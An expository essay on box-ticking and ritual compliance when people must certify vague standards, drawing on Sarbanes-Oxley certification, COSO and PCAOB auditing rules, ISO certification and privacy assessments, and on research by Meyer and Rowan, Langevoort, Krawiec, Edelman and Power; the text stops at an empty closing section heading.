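# Box-ticking and ritual compliance when people must certify vague standards

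## What a certification is and what a vague standard leaves open

In a certification, a named person or firm signs a declaration that something meets a requirement. Governments, customers and professional bodies rely on certifications when they cannot inspect everything themselves. Company officers certify financial controls, private auditors certify quality and environmental management, public agencies sign off on privacy reviews, and some recent laws place comparable duties on developers of AI models. These requirements vary greatly in precision. Some specify a measurement, while others require something to be "effective", "adequate" or "reasonable" without saying how to tell whether it is.

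Testing a pressure relief valve on a tank truck is a matter of measurement. The valve lets vapour out when the pressure inside climbs too high, before the tank can burst. The US regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Pressure relief* defines "set pressure" as the pressure at which the relief system starts to open. On tanks whose cargo corrodes the valve, someone must take the valve off and test it. In reply to an enquiry of November 2013, PHMSA, the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, explained that the valve must stay shut until the pressure reaches the required setting and must have opened by the time it reaches 110 percent of that setting. If the required set pressure is 50 pounds per square inch (psi), the valve passes if it opens anywhere from 50 to 55 psi. An inspector with a test bench and a good gauge can determine whether it passes. If a second inspector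 repeats the test and disagrees, somebody has probably made a mistake.

The inspector's signature covers only whether the valve met the numbers that regulators chose. Those numbers vary: the federal rule for rail tank cars, which FindLaw reproduces, sets a tolerance of plus or minus 3 percent for valves that open above 100 psi. A valve meant to open at 200 psi that opened at 215 would pass the truck test but fall outside the rail tolerance. The regulator had already answered the engineering question of whether 110 percent is low enough to keep a tank from bursting.

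Suppose a finance director must certify that her company's controls over payments are "effective". One control might be that a second employee approves every payment above $10,000. A checker can establish that the procedure exists in writing, that the approver has the authority to approve, and that all 40 payments in a sample carry an approval. No measurement can settle whether the approver reads the invoices, how many missing approvals would make the control ineffective, or whether the controls as a whole would catch a fraud that nobody in the company has thought of. A year without a discovered error is weak evidence that the controls work, because poor controls also leave errors undiscovered. Two competent checkers can review the same files and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

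### The basic terms

The inspector and the finance director each sign an attestation, a statement that a requirement has been met, for which others can hold the signer responsible. To certify something is to make such a statement. A certification regime is the set of rules on who must attest, what they must attest to, who checks the statement, and what happens if it is false. An assessor is an outside auditor, certifier or evaluator who does the checking.

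A vague standard names a quality to reach but gives no test that settles whether anyone has reached it. In Australian competition law, for example, judges may take a firm's compliance programme into account when they set the penalty for a breach. Parker and Nielsen reported in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006) that judges consider whether the programme was "substantial", whether the firm "actively implemented" it and whether the implementation was "successful". None of these terms has a defined threshold, and "successful" is an odd criterion to apply when the firm has breached the law.

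Box-ticking, or ritual compliance, means carrying out and recording the steps that show compliance without regard to whether they reduce the risk. Critics also call this "cosmetic compliance". Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the largest Australian businesses and judged their competition and consumer-protection programmes to be, on the whole, "partial, symbolic and half-hearted", though enforcement action by the regulator improved them. Such action was rare. In the financial year 2003–04 the regulator received 48,724 complaints and inquiries and took 20 matters to litigation. The survey measured compliance programmes, which are looser than signed attestations, but firms face much the same temptation to tick boxes when they expect that nobody will ever check how they applied the word "substantial".

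Defensive paperwork is any record made mainly to protect the signer or the firm from blame. It overlaps with box-ticking, but either can occur without the other. A supervisor who fills in a hazard form without looking at the machine is ticking a box, whatever her reasons. If she inspects the machine carefully and then writes three memos to prove she warned her boss, she has done real work, and the memos are defensive paperwork.

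### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call the valve requirement a rule and the requirement of effective controls a standard. A rule fixes in advance what counts as a breach: drive no faster than 100 kilometres an hour. A standard states the quality, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and a court decides afterwards whether the driver met it. (The word has an everyday sense too, a published specification like those for screw threads or quality management, and a document of that kind may contain rules and vague standards side by side.)

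Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two by when the law's content is worked out and how much effort that takes. Rules typically take more work to create, because the lawmaker has to decide their content beforehand. Standards take more work to use, because people must predict what they will require and a judge must later decide how they apply to past conduct. When people can easily find out how a rule applies to something they are planning, their conduct is more likely to follow the law's content than under a standard whose content is settled only after they act. Kaplow treated how detailed a law is as a separate question. That distinction is useful because a long, detailed document can still be vague if its requirements depend on words like "appropriate".

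Precise rules work best when the cases they cover are alike. A pressure limit that suits one tank valve suits thousands like it, but an approval threshold that suits a chain of bakeries would be absurd at an investment bank. A rule long enough to cover both businesses would still miss whatever the bank invents next year. Rules forbid some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. A lawmaker who writes "effective" avoids this problem by leaving someone else to decide what counts as effective.

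Certification makes a vague standard harder on the person who has to sign. A driver can drive and leave a court to decide later what "reasonable" meant, but the signer of an attestation has to declare that she has met the standard before any court or regulator has settled what it requires of a firm like hers. She naturally looks for something more definite to sign against, and the lawyers, consultants and auditors who supply it have their own interests.

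### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists of organisations use the term decoupling for the gap that tends to open between what an organisation has on paper and what goes on inside it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures (departments, policies, programmes) because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as things a proper organisation has. The prevailing theory was that organisations build these structures to coordinate complex work, but field researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and that decisions were not carried out. A personnel department or a safety programme brings legitimacy, and with it money and better odds of survival, whether or not it improves the work. It can also offer legal protection. Meyer and Rowan wrote of accepted techniques in general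 that "their use displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", a description that also fits defensive paperwork.

This causes trouble because general prescriptions fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. If managers enforced the formal structure strictly, they would only create a record of its failures. So they loosen the connection between the structure and the work by delegating to professionals, leaving goals ambiguous, turning inspection into a ceremony and avoiding collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan write: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". They did not think of this as fraud. In their account, people in such organisations often work hard to make things function informally, and the arrangement depends on the assumption that everybody is acting in good faith. Inspection threatens that assumption, which is one reason to expect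 organisations to keep it shallow.

The paper is theoretical and tests none of its propositions, but its account of where decoupling should be common fits the valve and the payment controls. Organisations whose output outsiders can easily appraise have to get the work right, while those whose output is hard to appraise depend more on conforming to accepted forms. The paper contrasts cars, which customers and governments can inspect individually, with high school graduates, whom nobody can so easily discredit.

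Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but does not follow it. In means-ends decoupling, people follow the policy, but it does little for the goal. Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential form because growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to do what their policies say. They based this on their reading of earlier research, not a count of cases. They expected means-ends decoupling where it is hard to tell which practices bring about the result. They also expected organisations that try to monitor such work to become more complex internally, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their core goals.

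Ordinary workplaces offer examples of each. *Lost in Translation*, by Voxted, Kappel and Hasle, describes a gap between policy and practice, drawing on 88 interviews about health and safety at four large companies in Greenland. The chief executives all called a safe working environment a priority and seemed to favour having a safety organisation at their sites, but most sites had none. One middle manager explained the structure of the safety organisation, then answered "Never" when the interviewer asked how often its members met.

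The risk assessment that each workplace had to complete at least every three years illustrates a gap between means and ends. A safety representative confirmed that staff filled it in and that someone in the capital, Nuuk, monitored it, but said that nothing had changed as a result. At another company, a middle manager hoped that workers would give the ventilation a bad mark so that the site could get money to fix it. An error in the Greenlandic translation confused the workers, and the completed assessment showed no ventilation problem.

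Voxted and colleagues use "means-ends" rather loosely. They include committee meetings that local managers never held, which are examples of policy-practice decoupling under Bromley and Powell's definition. They also found a minority of units with active safety work, including one that met every two weeks. Local managers took far more interest than usual where customers demanded certificates and audits. This counts somewhat in favour of certification, but a manager may care about passing the audit without caring much about the ventilation.

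The distinction affects what an outside check can catch. An assessor who compares the manual with the shop floor can discover that a committee never meets. But the same comparison finds no problem when staff complete every risk assessment on time and the hazards remain unchanged. To notice that, the assessor has to look at the hazards or the accidents. Someone who certifies that the assessments were completed is also making a true statement, though perhaps a worthless one, whereas certifying that the committee meets would be false.

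### Three certification regimes

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. Section 404 of the act requires the management of public companies to report each year on whether their internal control over financial reporting is effective. The chief executive and the chief financial officer sign certifications that accompany the report. Management may not call the controls effective if it knows of a material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough that the controls could fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in the accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls, but many smaller companies are exempt from this check. A false claim can lead to action by the securities regulator, shareholder lawsuits and, for officers who knowingly certify a false report, criminal penalties.

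The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for management systems, which are the documented policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to pursue an aim such as quality (ISO 9001), environmental protection (ISO 14001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO does not issue certificates itself. A company hires a private certification body, which audits the management system, issues the certificate and returns for periodic checks. Certification means that the management system meets the standard's requirements, but not necessarily that the products are good or the river is clean. A company that falls short can lose its certificate and any customers who insist on one, but ISO cannot fine it.

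A privacy impact assessment is an organisation's own written analysis of what a project will do with personal data, how that could harm the people concerned and how the organisation will limit the harm. In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to prepare one for many new systems and have it reviewed by the agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a similar assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The GDPR doesn't require a signature, though many organisations add one. The organisation must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, but must consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain after its precautions, so often no outsider sees the document before the project starts. A company that skips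 a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A thin assessment is harder to punish than a missing one, for the same reasons that "effective" is hard to check.

### From wording to risk

In each of these regimes, words on paper can lower a real risk only by way of five steps:

1. Wording: a legislature or standards body writes the requirement.
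2. Interpretation: somebody turns "effective" or "high risk" into things that staff can do and record.
3. Signature: a named person or firm attests, after asking for as much evidence as seems prudent.
4. Outside check: an assessor, a regulator or a court tests the attestation, if anyone does.
5. Effect on risk: the accounts contain fewer misstatements, or the workplace has fewer accidents, than they would have had otherwise.

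The wording of the valve requirement leaves little to interpret, and the inspector who checks the signature repeats the same measurement. When controls must be "effective", a mistake at the second step can go unnoticed through the rest. If the checklist omits the thing that later goes wrong, the officer can still truthfully sign that staff completed it, and the assessor can carefully confirm that they did.

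## How a vague duty becomes a checklist

Section 404 gave very little guidance to a finance director who had to certify that controls were "effective". It required management to assess the controls every year and accept responsibility for "an adequate internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting" (quoted in Krawiec, 2003, *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*). Congress did not define "adequate" or "effective". Regulators and private bodies supplied the definitions over the next two years, and at each stage companies had more to write down.

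### From the statute to the auditing standard

To turn the statute into a working rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, required management to judge the company's controls against a "suitable, recognized control framework" that a body of experts had drawn up and circulated for public comment. If the SEC had instead listed the controls that every company needs, the list would have had to suit both a bakery chain and an investment bank. Under the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), a notice that contains the auditing standard for section 404, a suitable framework must be free from bias and relevant, omit nothing that would alter the conclusion, and permit "reasonably consistent" measurement of a company's controls.

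The obvious candidate for American companies was *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO) had published in 1992, ten years before the act. COSO is a group of private associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its framework divides internal control into five components: the control environment (roughly, the integrity and habits of the people at the top), risk assessment, control activities such as approvals and reconciliations, information and communication, and monitoring. Companies could choose another framework if it met the conditions, but their auditors would still have had instructions based on COSO's. Those instructions came from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created, which had named COSO's framework as suitable.

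Those instructions were Auditing Standard No. 2, which the PCAOB adopted in March 2004 and replaced in 2007. It finally defined "effective" as the absence of any material weakness, and defined a material weakness as a flaw, or several together, that left "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement getting through. The PCAOB took "remote" from an accounting rule on uncertain losses, where it means the chance is "slight". So the finance director had to decide whether the chance of a serious error getting past her controls was slight or more than slight. Nobody attached a number to either, so the new definition didn't give her a threshold she could measure.

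The same phrase also determined how much of the company to examine. Under the standard, an account was "significant" if there was more than a remote likelihood that it could contain misstatements with a material effect, either alone or when added to others. The auditor had to judge that likelihood as if the company had no controls at all, so few large accounts could be left out. One example in the standard is fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. A company may buy and sell them so rarely that an auditor of the accounts sees little risk and simply checks the balances. In an audit of the controls, the account was still significant because of its size.

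For each significant account, the auditor then worked out which of five assertions were relevant, such as that the assets or transactions exist, that the records are complete and that the values are right. Every year, the auditor needed evidence about the controls over each relevant assertion for each significant account. A company with 20 significant accounts and three relevant assertions for each would have 60 combinations to cover. One control can cover several combinations, but a company whose divisions keep their books differently may have to treat each division's accounts separately.

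Auditors could skip a control that duplicated one they had already tested, and concentrate on the controls that mattered most to each objective. But before leaving a control out, they had to be confident that a flaw in it, combined with flaws elsewhere, could not add up to a material weakness. Because the threshold was "more than remote", the cautious choice was usually to test.

### The paperwork behind one invoice review

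In one of the PCAOB's examples, a sales manager receives a report of invoices with unusually high or low gross margins, the share of the price left after the cost of the goods. If a product normally earns 40 percent and one invoice shows 85, someone may have mistyped the price or invented the sale. Before section 404, a conscientious manager could read the report, call the warehouse about the odd invoices and throw the report away.

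The table shows the records that a company might come to keep about her review.

| Source of the duty | Requirement | Records of the invoice review |
|---|---|---|
| Section 404 | An annual assessment of the controls as a whole | None specific to the review |
| SEC rule and COSO | Judge the controls against a recognised framework | An entry that places the review among the "control activities" |
| Auditing Standard No. 2: design | Show how transactions flow, where errors could arise and who performs the controls | A flowchart from order to ledger, and a description of the review and the errors it should catch |
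| Auditing Standard No. 2: management's test | Support the assessment with more than people's answers to questions | The margin reports, the manager's notes on each odd invoice and a tester's worksheet |
| Auditing Standard No. 2: auditor's test | Gather enough independent evidence for an opinion | Notes tracing a sale through the system, a sample of reports and a written conclusion |

Much of this is reasonable. Nobody can check a report that the manager has thrown away, and her assurance that she always follows up odd invoices is weak evidence. But under the standard, a company that had not adequately documented the design of a relevant control had a deficiency even if the control worked, and the auditor could conclude that the deficiency was a material weakness. The auditor could also refuse to give an opinion if management lacked the evidence to support its assessment.

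Some of the work also had to be done twice. Management could not base its own assessment on the auditor's tests. The auditor could use some of the company's internal auditors' work, but had to gather the main evidence for the opinion independently and could not rely on the sales manager's assessment of her own review. The sales manager might therefore explain the same report to an internal tester in September and to the outside auditor in November.

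The PCAOB saw the danger of box-ticking. Its standard, published in the SEC notice, gives the example of a signature on a bundle of payment documents, where the employee may have signed after "only a cursory review" or none. If the signature was not persuasive evidence, the auditor had to repeat the check by recalculating the prices and totals. Auditors could also ask the signer what she looked for and how many errors she had found. If she had never found one, the auditor had to consider whether errors were rare or she did not know how to spot them. An auditor who asked these questions seriously would catch a lot of ritual compliance.

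Checking a sum is much easier than checking a judgement. Any competent auditor can add up an invoice again. To decide whether a sales manager was right to accept a customer's explanation for an 85 percent margin, the auditor needs to know the product, the customer and perhaps the week of the sale. It is quicker to confirm that the manager wrote down an explanation, and a reviewer at the audit firm can verify that the auditor confirmed it.

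### Who gains from a longer checklist

In *Internal Controls After Sarbanes-Oxley* (2006), Donald Langevoort, an American scholar of securities law, examines why companies and their advisers read such duties so expansively. He begins with a gap in the law, which never specifies whom internal controls should benefit. Suppose new controls cost a company $2 million a year and save its shareholders an expected $500,000 in losses from error and fraud. The company should not buy them if they exist for those shareholders, but the extra $1.5 million might be well spent if they exist for investors in general, who may trust the whole market more when every company has them. Nobody can measure that wider benefit with confidence, so almost any cost can be justified.

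Langevoort then turned to the people who influence when a company decides it has done enough. Auditors gained leverage, because a company needs their opinion and they decide how much evidence is enough. A chief financial officer who thinks another round of testing is pointless has to persuade the auditor who will judge her work. Lawyers stress the personal liability of directors and officers, who readily spend the company's money to protect their own savings and reputations. Consultants and software sellers offer remedies for the dangers that the lawyers have described. Firms also copy their peers, because after a scandal it's hard to explain to a court why a company had fewer controls than its competitors.

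Langevoort thought that auditors might concentrate on documentation, for which they could bill many hours, and avoid the places where managers could cheat. Testing reconciliations is steady work that junior staff can do without offending anyone, whereas challenging a chief executive about an optimistic estimate may offend the client who pays the bill. Yet senior managers are best placed to get round the controls, and the PCAOB acknowledged in the standard that management override can defeat them.

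But the PCAOB required auditors to evaluate the controls aimed at fraud, do their own work on the control environment, and rely less on other people's testing where managers could more easily override a control. If Langevoort was right, auditors could neglect the purpose of these instructions while filling their files with the routine tests that the standard also required. To settle the matter, somebody would have to compare the hours auditors spent on routine transactions with those they spent on senior managers' estimates and adjustments, then see where the later frauds occurred.

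Langevoort conceded that his evidence was partly anecdotal and that self-interested pressure might still produce a net benefit. A burglar-alarm salesman who exaggerates the crime rate may sell people more protection than they need and still make the street safer. Langevoort's argument is good reason to expect too much spending on controls, particularly those that are easy to document, but it isn't evidence that the controls didn't work.

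Selling compliance advice and training was an established business before section 404 took effect. Krawiec described ethics and compliance consulting as a multi-billion-dollar industry that was growing after the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco. She also cited a book on diversity training that counted more than 5,000 trainers and consultants in that field in 1995. Human resource managers reported in the book that they received up to thirty brochures a week. These figures show that many people were eager to explain to companies what a vague duty required, but not how much of the demand the sellers created, since the laws and the lawsuits under them also gave companies reason to seek help.

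### When firms' own structures become the legal test

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens after the checklist has spread. In her theory of "legal endogeneity", organisations help shape the meaning of the laws that govern them. She developed it from American employment discrimination law, which prohibits discrimination but does not require employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures, written policies and formal evaluations. As these structures became normal, lawyers assured their clients that they offered protection and argued the same to judges. Judges, many of whom had once led or represented large organisations, began to see the structures as signs of fair treatment.

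Edelman set out the full theory in her book *Working Law* (2016). As *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises it, organisations develop practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it, and these practices then redefine how judges interpret compliance. The first half is close to Meyer and Rowan's account of how formal structures bring legitimacy. Edelman added that courts, which could have exposed an empty structure, accept it as evidence of compliance.

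In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied how judges treated employers' structures, such as grievance procedures, in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned such structures, treated them as relevant, and deferred to them. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge inferred from a structure that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was adequate or effective. Judges deferred more often over time, and were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required a ruling on something that nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent.

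That last finding matters for any certification of a vague standard, since an assessor who can't observe "effectiveness" has the same reason to look for visible substitutes. The study also found more deference in cases about intent than in cases about a hostile work environment, although Supreme Court decisions had made grievance procedures legally relevant to hostile-environment cases. But those decisions date from 1998 and the sample ends in 1999, so most of the opinions came too early for the judges to have followed them, which weakens the comparison.

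Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred. The pattern was especially strong among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favourable to employees, so a simple preference for business does not explain it well. The researchers suggested that judges were taking a mental shortcut, in which they associated a grievance procedure with a rational and fair employer, and that a busy judge may not question this impression.

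The association could also arise because judges who already think the employee has a weak case cite the grievance procedure as one more reason to rule for the employer. In that case, the deference did not cause the ruling. The sample also consists of written opinions, so it leaves out disputes that ended in a private settlement.

Some of these structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cited research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), who found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little to improve the position of women and minorities. Agreements with federal officials that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion, and held the employer accountable for meeting them, did increase the number of women and minority managers. A judge who infers fairness from the presence of any structure will therefore be right about some employers but unable to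 tell which.

COSO's rise fits Edelman's theory only in part. The similarity is that private associations wrote the framework, and ten years later it became the practical test of a legal duty. But the SEC and the PCAOB adopted this approach openly, through published rules, while judges in the employment cases came to rely on employers' structures case by case. Section 404 also required many companies to have an auditor test whether the controls worked, whereas a judge who defers in Edelman's sense accepts a structure without examining whether it works. A judge who treated a clean section 404 report as proof that the accounts were honest would be closer to what Edelman describes.

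### Compliance as a shield

Krawiec's explanation relies much more on calculation. In many fields, American law reduces or removes an organisation's liability if the organisation can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. Under the federal guidelines for sentencing organisations, a programme can qualify as effective even if it failed to prevent the offence before the court. That is sensible, since no programme can stop every crime by employees, but it means that the offence itself, the most obvious evidence of failure, does not prove the programme ineffective.

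Courts and regulators find it hard to judge whether a compliance programme is effective, especially after the event, while the outward signs of effectiveness are easy to copy. A company that profits from misconduct can adopt a code of ethics, send its staff to training and expect a smaller penalty if caught. Krawiec gave two reasons why a company might want a programme that does not work. Breaking the law may be profitable if penalties are low or detection is unreliable, or the company's managers may benefit from the misconduct while bearing few of the losses.

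Honest companies also buy extra training and longer codes of conduct, even if they have better ways to prevent misconduct. They do so because some employee of a large organisation will eventually break the law, however sincere its managers are, and the company will then face harsh treatment if its compliance programme looks less extensive than the industry standard. Krawiec expected the law to deter too little misconduct while companies spent too much on programmes that arguably do not work.

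Krawiec compared a vague law to an incomplete contract, one that leaves some terms for the parties to settle later. People who favour cooperative regulation tend to see this as a chance for regulated firms to contribute what they know. She thought they underestimated the opportunism that follows when the details are worked out in practice and enforcement. The parties with the greatest stake in the meaning of "effective" are the businesses and the compliance profession, in which she included lawyers, consultants and companies' own compliance staff.

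Krawiec wrote that most managers no doubt had a genuine commitment to preventing violations, and she did not claim that compliance programmes are inherently bad. Her argument fits section 404 only in part. The section imposes a duty on public companies in general, whereas the sentencing guidelines offer lighter sentences to organisations that adopt a programme. An auditor's test under section 404 also makes it harder to pass off an empty control as a real one. Krawiec wrote before the PCAOB adopted its standard, so she could not have examined how section 404 worked in practice.

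### Where the explanations differ

Langevoort, Krawiec and Edelman would each explain the sales manager's thick file of margin reports differently. Langevoort would attribute much of its thickness to auditors and consultants, but would allow that she may still be catching bad invoices. Krawiec would suspect that the company keeps the file to protect itself, whether or not anyone investigates the invoices. On Edelman's account, nobody needs to be greedy or deceitful, because the manager, the auditor and eventually the judge may all sincerely believe that a well-run company has such a file.

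The remedy depends on the cause of the paperwork. Limiting what auditors may demand would reduce it if Langevoort is right, but a company that keeps records to protect itself legally would keep them anyway. Ending lenient legal treatment for companies with compliance programmes would remove the incentive that worried Krawiec, but it might have little effect on a judge who has come to associate written procedures with fairness.

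Langevoort's explanation would be weaker if companies with little exposure to auditors and consultants produced just as much documentation, or if auditors spent most of their effort where senior managers had the most freedom to manipulate the accounts. High spending alone would not confirm it, because companies with poor controls have good reason to spend heavily.

Krawiec's claim would be in doubt if companies that adopted the programmes mainly to reduce their liability went on to commit fewer violations than similar companies without them. Counting detected violations would not be enough to test this, since a good programme may uncover misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The claim would also be weaker if prosecutors and judges could reliably tell a sham programme from a real one.

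Edelman's argument would be weaker if employers with the usual structures discriminate less than others, because judges would then have good reason to treat those structures as evidence. A more direct test would be to give judges case files that differ only in whether the employer has a grievance procedure, and compare their rulings. If the procedure made no difference, judges in the real cases were probably citing it to support conclusions they had reached on other grounds.

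## How signers protect themselves

The sales manager's file of margin reports eventually supports the certificates that the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company sign four times a year about its financial report. Neither of them has seen the invoices, so they rely on what other people have told them and have good reason to keep a record of it.

### What the chief executive signs

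Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2010), requires both officers to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it. They must also certify that, "based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing needed to keep it from being misleading, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition and results. Finally, they certify that they are responsible for the internal controls, have evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and have told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

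The phrase becomes "based on my knowledge" on the certificate itself, where it qualifies only the officer's statements about the accuracy of the report and the accounts. It doesn't apply to her statements that she reviewed the report, evaluated the controls and told the auditors about fraud, because those concern her own conduct. She must also certify that she and her fellow signer designed the controls so that people in the company and its subsidiaries would make material information known to them, which a chief executive who had arranged not to hear bad news could not honestly do.

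Section 906, which is in the U.S. Code's criminal title, requires the same two officers to provide a second written statement. They must certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's condition "in all material respects". The section does not qualify this statement with the officer's knowledge, but the penalties depend on it. An officer who signs "knowing" that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If she does so "willfully", the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. The section does not define "willfully", which in American criminal law often means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A chief executive who knowingly signs a false certificate is unlikely to think that this is allowed, so the line between the two penalties is not very clear.

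Signing false accounts by mistake is not a crime under section 906, so a chief executive who signs them because a subordinate deceived her has not violated it.

### A reason to keep a file

Suppose the accounts overstated profit by $40 million and prosecutors want to know what the chief executive believed when she signed. They will look for emails and minutes, and question people who were in the room. She will want to produce a folder containing the internal auditors' reports, signed assurances from 50 managers and a lawyer's note of the meeting at which she asked whether anyone had concerns. The folder can show why she thought the accounts were right, even though it can't show that they were.

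There is a decent case for a law that rewards this, because to fill the folder honestly she has to ask people questions, and some of them will tell her things she did not want to hear. But a knowledge test also makes it risky for her to receive bad news. If a memo in the folder warns that one plant has overvalued its stock, a prosecutor can use it to argue that she knew. An adviser who cared only about her defence would want plenty of reassuring documents and few alarming ones, and would prefer general questions such as "Are you aware of any material misstatement?" to specific ones such as "How many of the pumps in the Ohio warehouse could we still sell?" This strategy has limits, because American courts can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a likely fact as having known it.

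Another part of the act, section 304, creates a duty that does not mention knowledge. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must repay their bonuses and other incentive pay from the 12 months after the faulty report came out, along with any profit from selling the company's shares in those months. The text does not say that the misconduct must be theirs. A folder of assurances is much less useful against such a claim, so an officer who worries about one has more reason to find out about the pumps. The rule is also harsher on an honest executive who did everything she could.

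### From the plant to the chief executive

Much of the folder usually comes from sub-certification, in which subordinates sign assurances that the senior officers rely on. The act does not require this, but Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported that many companies were setting it up, partly to "let CEOs and CFOs breathe a little easier".

At a hypothetical company that makes industrial pumps at six plants, an error of $15 million would be material to the accounts. The controller of one plant, who is in charge of its books, suspects that $3 million worth of pumps in the warehouse are too old to sell. Every quarter she signs a statement that the plant's figures are correct to her knowledge, with a space at the bottom for exceptions.

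She may leave the space blank. The plant manager, whose bonus depends on the plant's profit and who has a say in her promotion, tells her that a buyer could still turn up. Or she may list the $3 million and send the statement to her division's finance chief, who has been told to pass on only items above $5 million. He files it and signs a clean statement. If the other five plants have the same problem, the company has overstated its stock by $18 million, though no single item exceeds the threshold. The corporate controller receives a full set of clean statements. The chief financial officer gets a one-line summary saying that everyone has signed, and she passes it on to the chief executive. Everyone above the division can sign in good faith, and the company publishes false accounts.

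The same chain could reveal the pumps. A controller who would never volunteer a complaint about her plant manager may still answer a direct question when she has to sign the answer. Once she has put the $3 million in writing, her superiors will find it awkward to explain later why they ignored it. Somebody will notice a missing form if she refuses to sign, but not a doubt she keeps to herself. The corporate controller could also collect every exception, whatever its size, and add them up, which would uncover the $18 million in an afternoon. She could send an internal auditor to any plant that has reported no exceptions for three years. These steps would make the signatures useful, though they cost more than collecting signatures alone.

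Urton Anderson, an accounting professor, told Compliance Week that sub-certification varied widely from company to company and that some systems were extremely sophisticated at assigning responsibility to the right managers. Donald Meiers, a partner at the law firm Steptoe & Johnson, was not impressed by how thoroughly companies had thought it through. *Please Sign Here*, FindLaw's guide to the certifications, warns that sub-certification could undermine the act's aim of making the chief executive and the chief financial officer ultimately responsible. Responsibility may end up with someone else, or nobody may know who has it.

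Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015) suggested that a subordinate who knows that her superior committed a fraud, and then certified that there was none, will feel less personal responsibility to report it. At the pump company, a warehouse clerk might reason that the controller signed the figures, so the lie is now the controller's business. People who know of a fraud are often well down the organisation, so if this is right, requiring more signatures could make a company less likely to hear from the employees best placed to report fraud.

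The effect of a form may also depend on the signer's relationship with the person who asks for it. In the experiment reported in *Subcertification and Relationship Quality*, subordinates on good terms with their manager put more effort into reporting an accurate accounting estimate than those on poor terms. The relationship also affected how they responded to a sub-certification requirement. Two plants could therefore use identical forms and get different results, and headquarters would have trouble telling from the forms alone which plant had which results.

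### Power's argument about blame

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave a general explanation for this behaviour in a lecture to English accountants in June 2004. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguished primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that the accounts are materially misstated, and the secondary risk is losing money or reputation as a result. At the pump company, the primary risk is that the pumps are worth less than the accounts show, and the finance chief's secondary risk is that people will blame her.

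Power argued that the professions, insurers and government agencies that society relies on to handle primary risks were spending more and more of their effort on secondary ones. In his account, organisations respond to a crisis by extending their formal controls and reporting. The controls need an auditable trail of documents. As the procedures become more detailed, worry about being seen to depart from them takes staff time and attention away from the original hazard. Each new regulation is reasonable in itself, but together they drive frank opinions "underground" or bury them in disclaimers.

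One of his examples was the student reference. Universities wrote increasingly bland references, which lost their value, so employers hired consultants to investigate applicants instead. A frank sentence such as "she is clever but misses deadlines" could have spared employers that expense, but it would have put the person who signed it at risk. He also reported that the British press expected accountants and lawyers to send the authorities a wave of "defensive" reports under new money-laundering rules, to manage their own legal risk.

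Power did not fault teachers, doctors or accountants for trying to avoid blame. He thought it completely rational to do so, and equally rational not to be the first to stop. He doubted that limiting auditors' legal liability would change much, because defensive habits had become part of how organisations worked. He wanted organisations to experiment more and the public to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong. He admitted that these suggestions were idealistic and underdeveloped.

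The lecture gives examples but does not measure how much effort went into managing either kind of risk. Power described his opening survey of old accountancy magazines as "impressionistic". He also acknowledged that the distinction between the two kinds of risk may be artificial for a firm whose main asset is its reputation, and that risk management had real benefits.

Another difficulty for Power's argument is that fear of blame can make people deal with the hazard. The finance chief's surest way to avoid blame for the old pumps is to send someone to count them. The argument works best when self-protection is much cheaper than solving the problem. Suppose counting and valuing the stock in six warehouses costs $200,000, and collecting 50 signatures costs almost nothing. A signer who expects the signatures to protect her will probably settle for them. If she expects a regulator to ask why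 nobody looked in the warehouses, she may pay for the count.

### Whether personal certification changed anything

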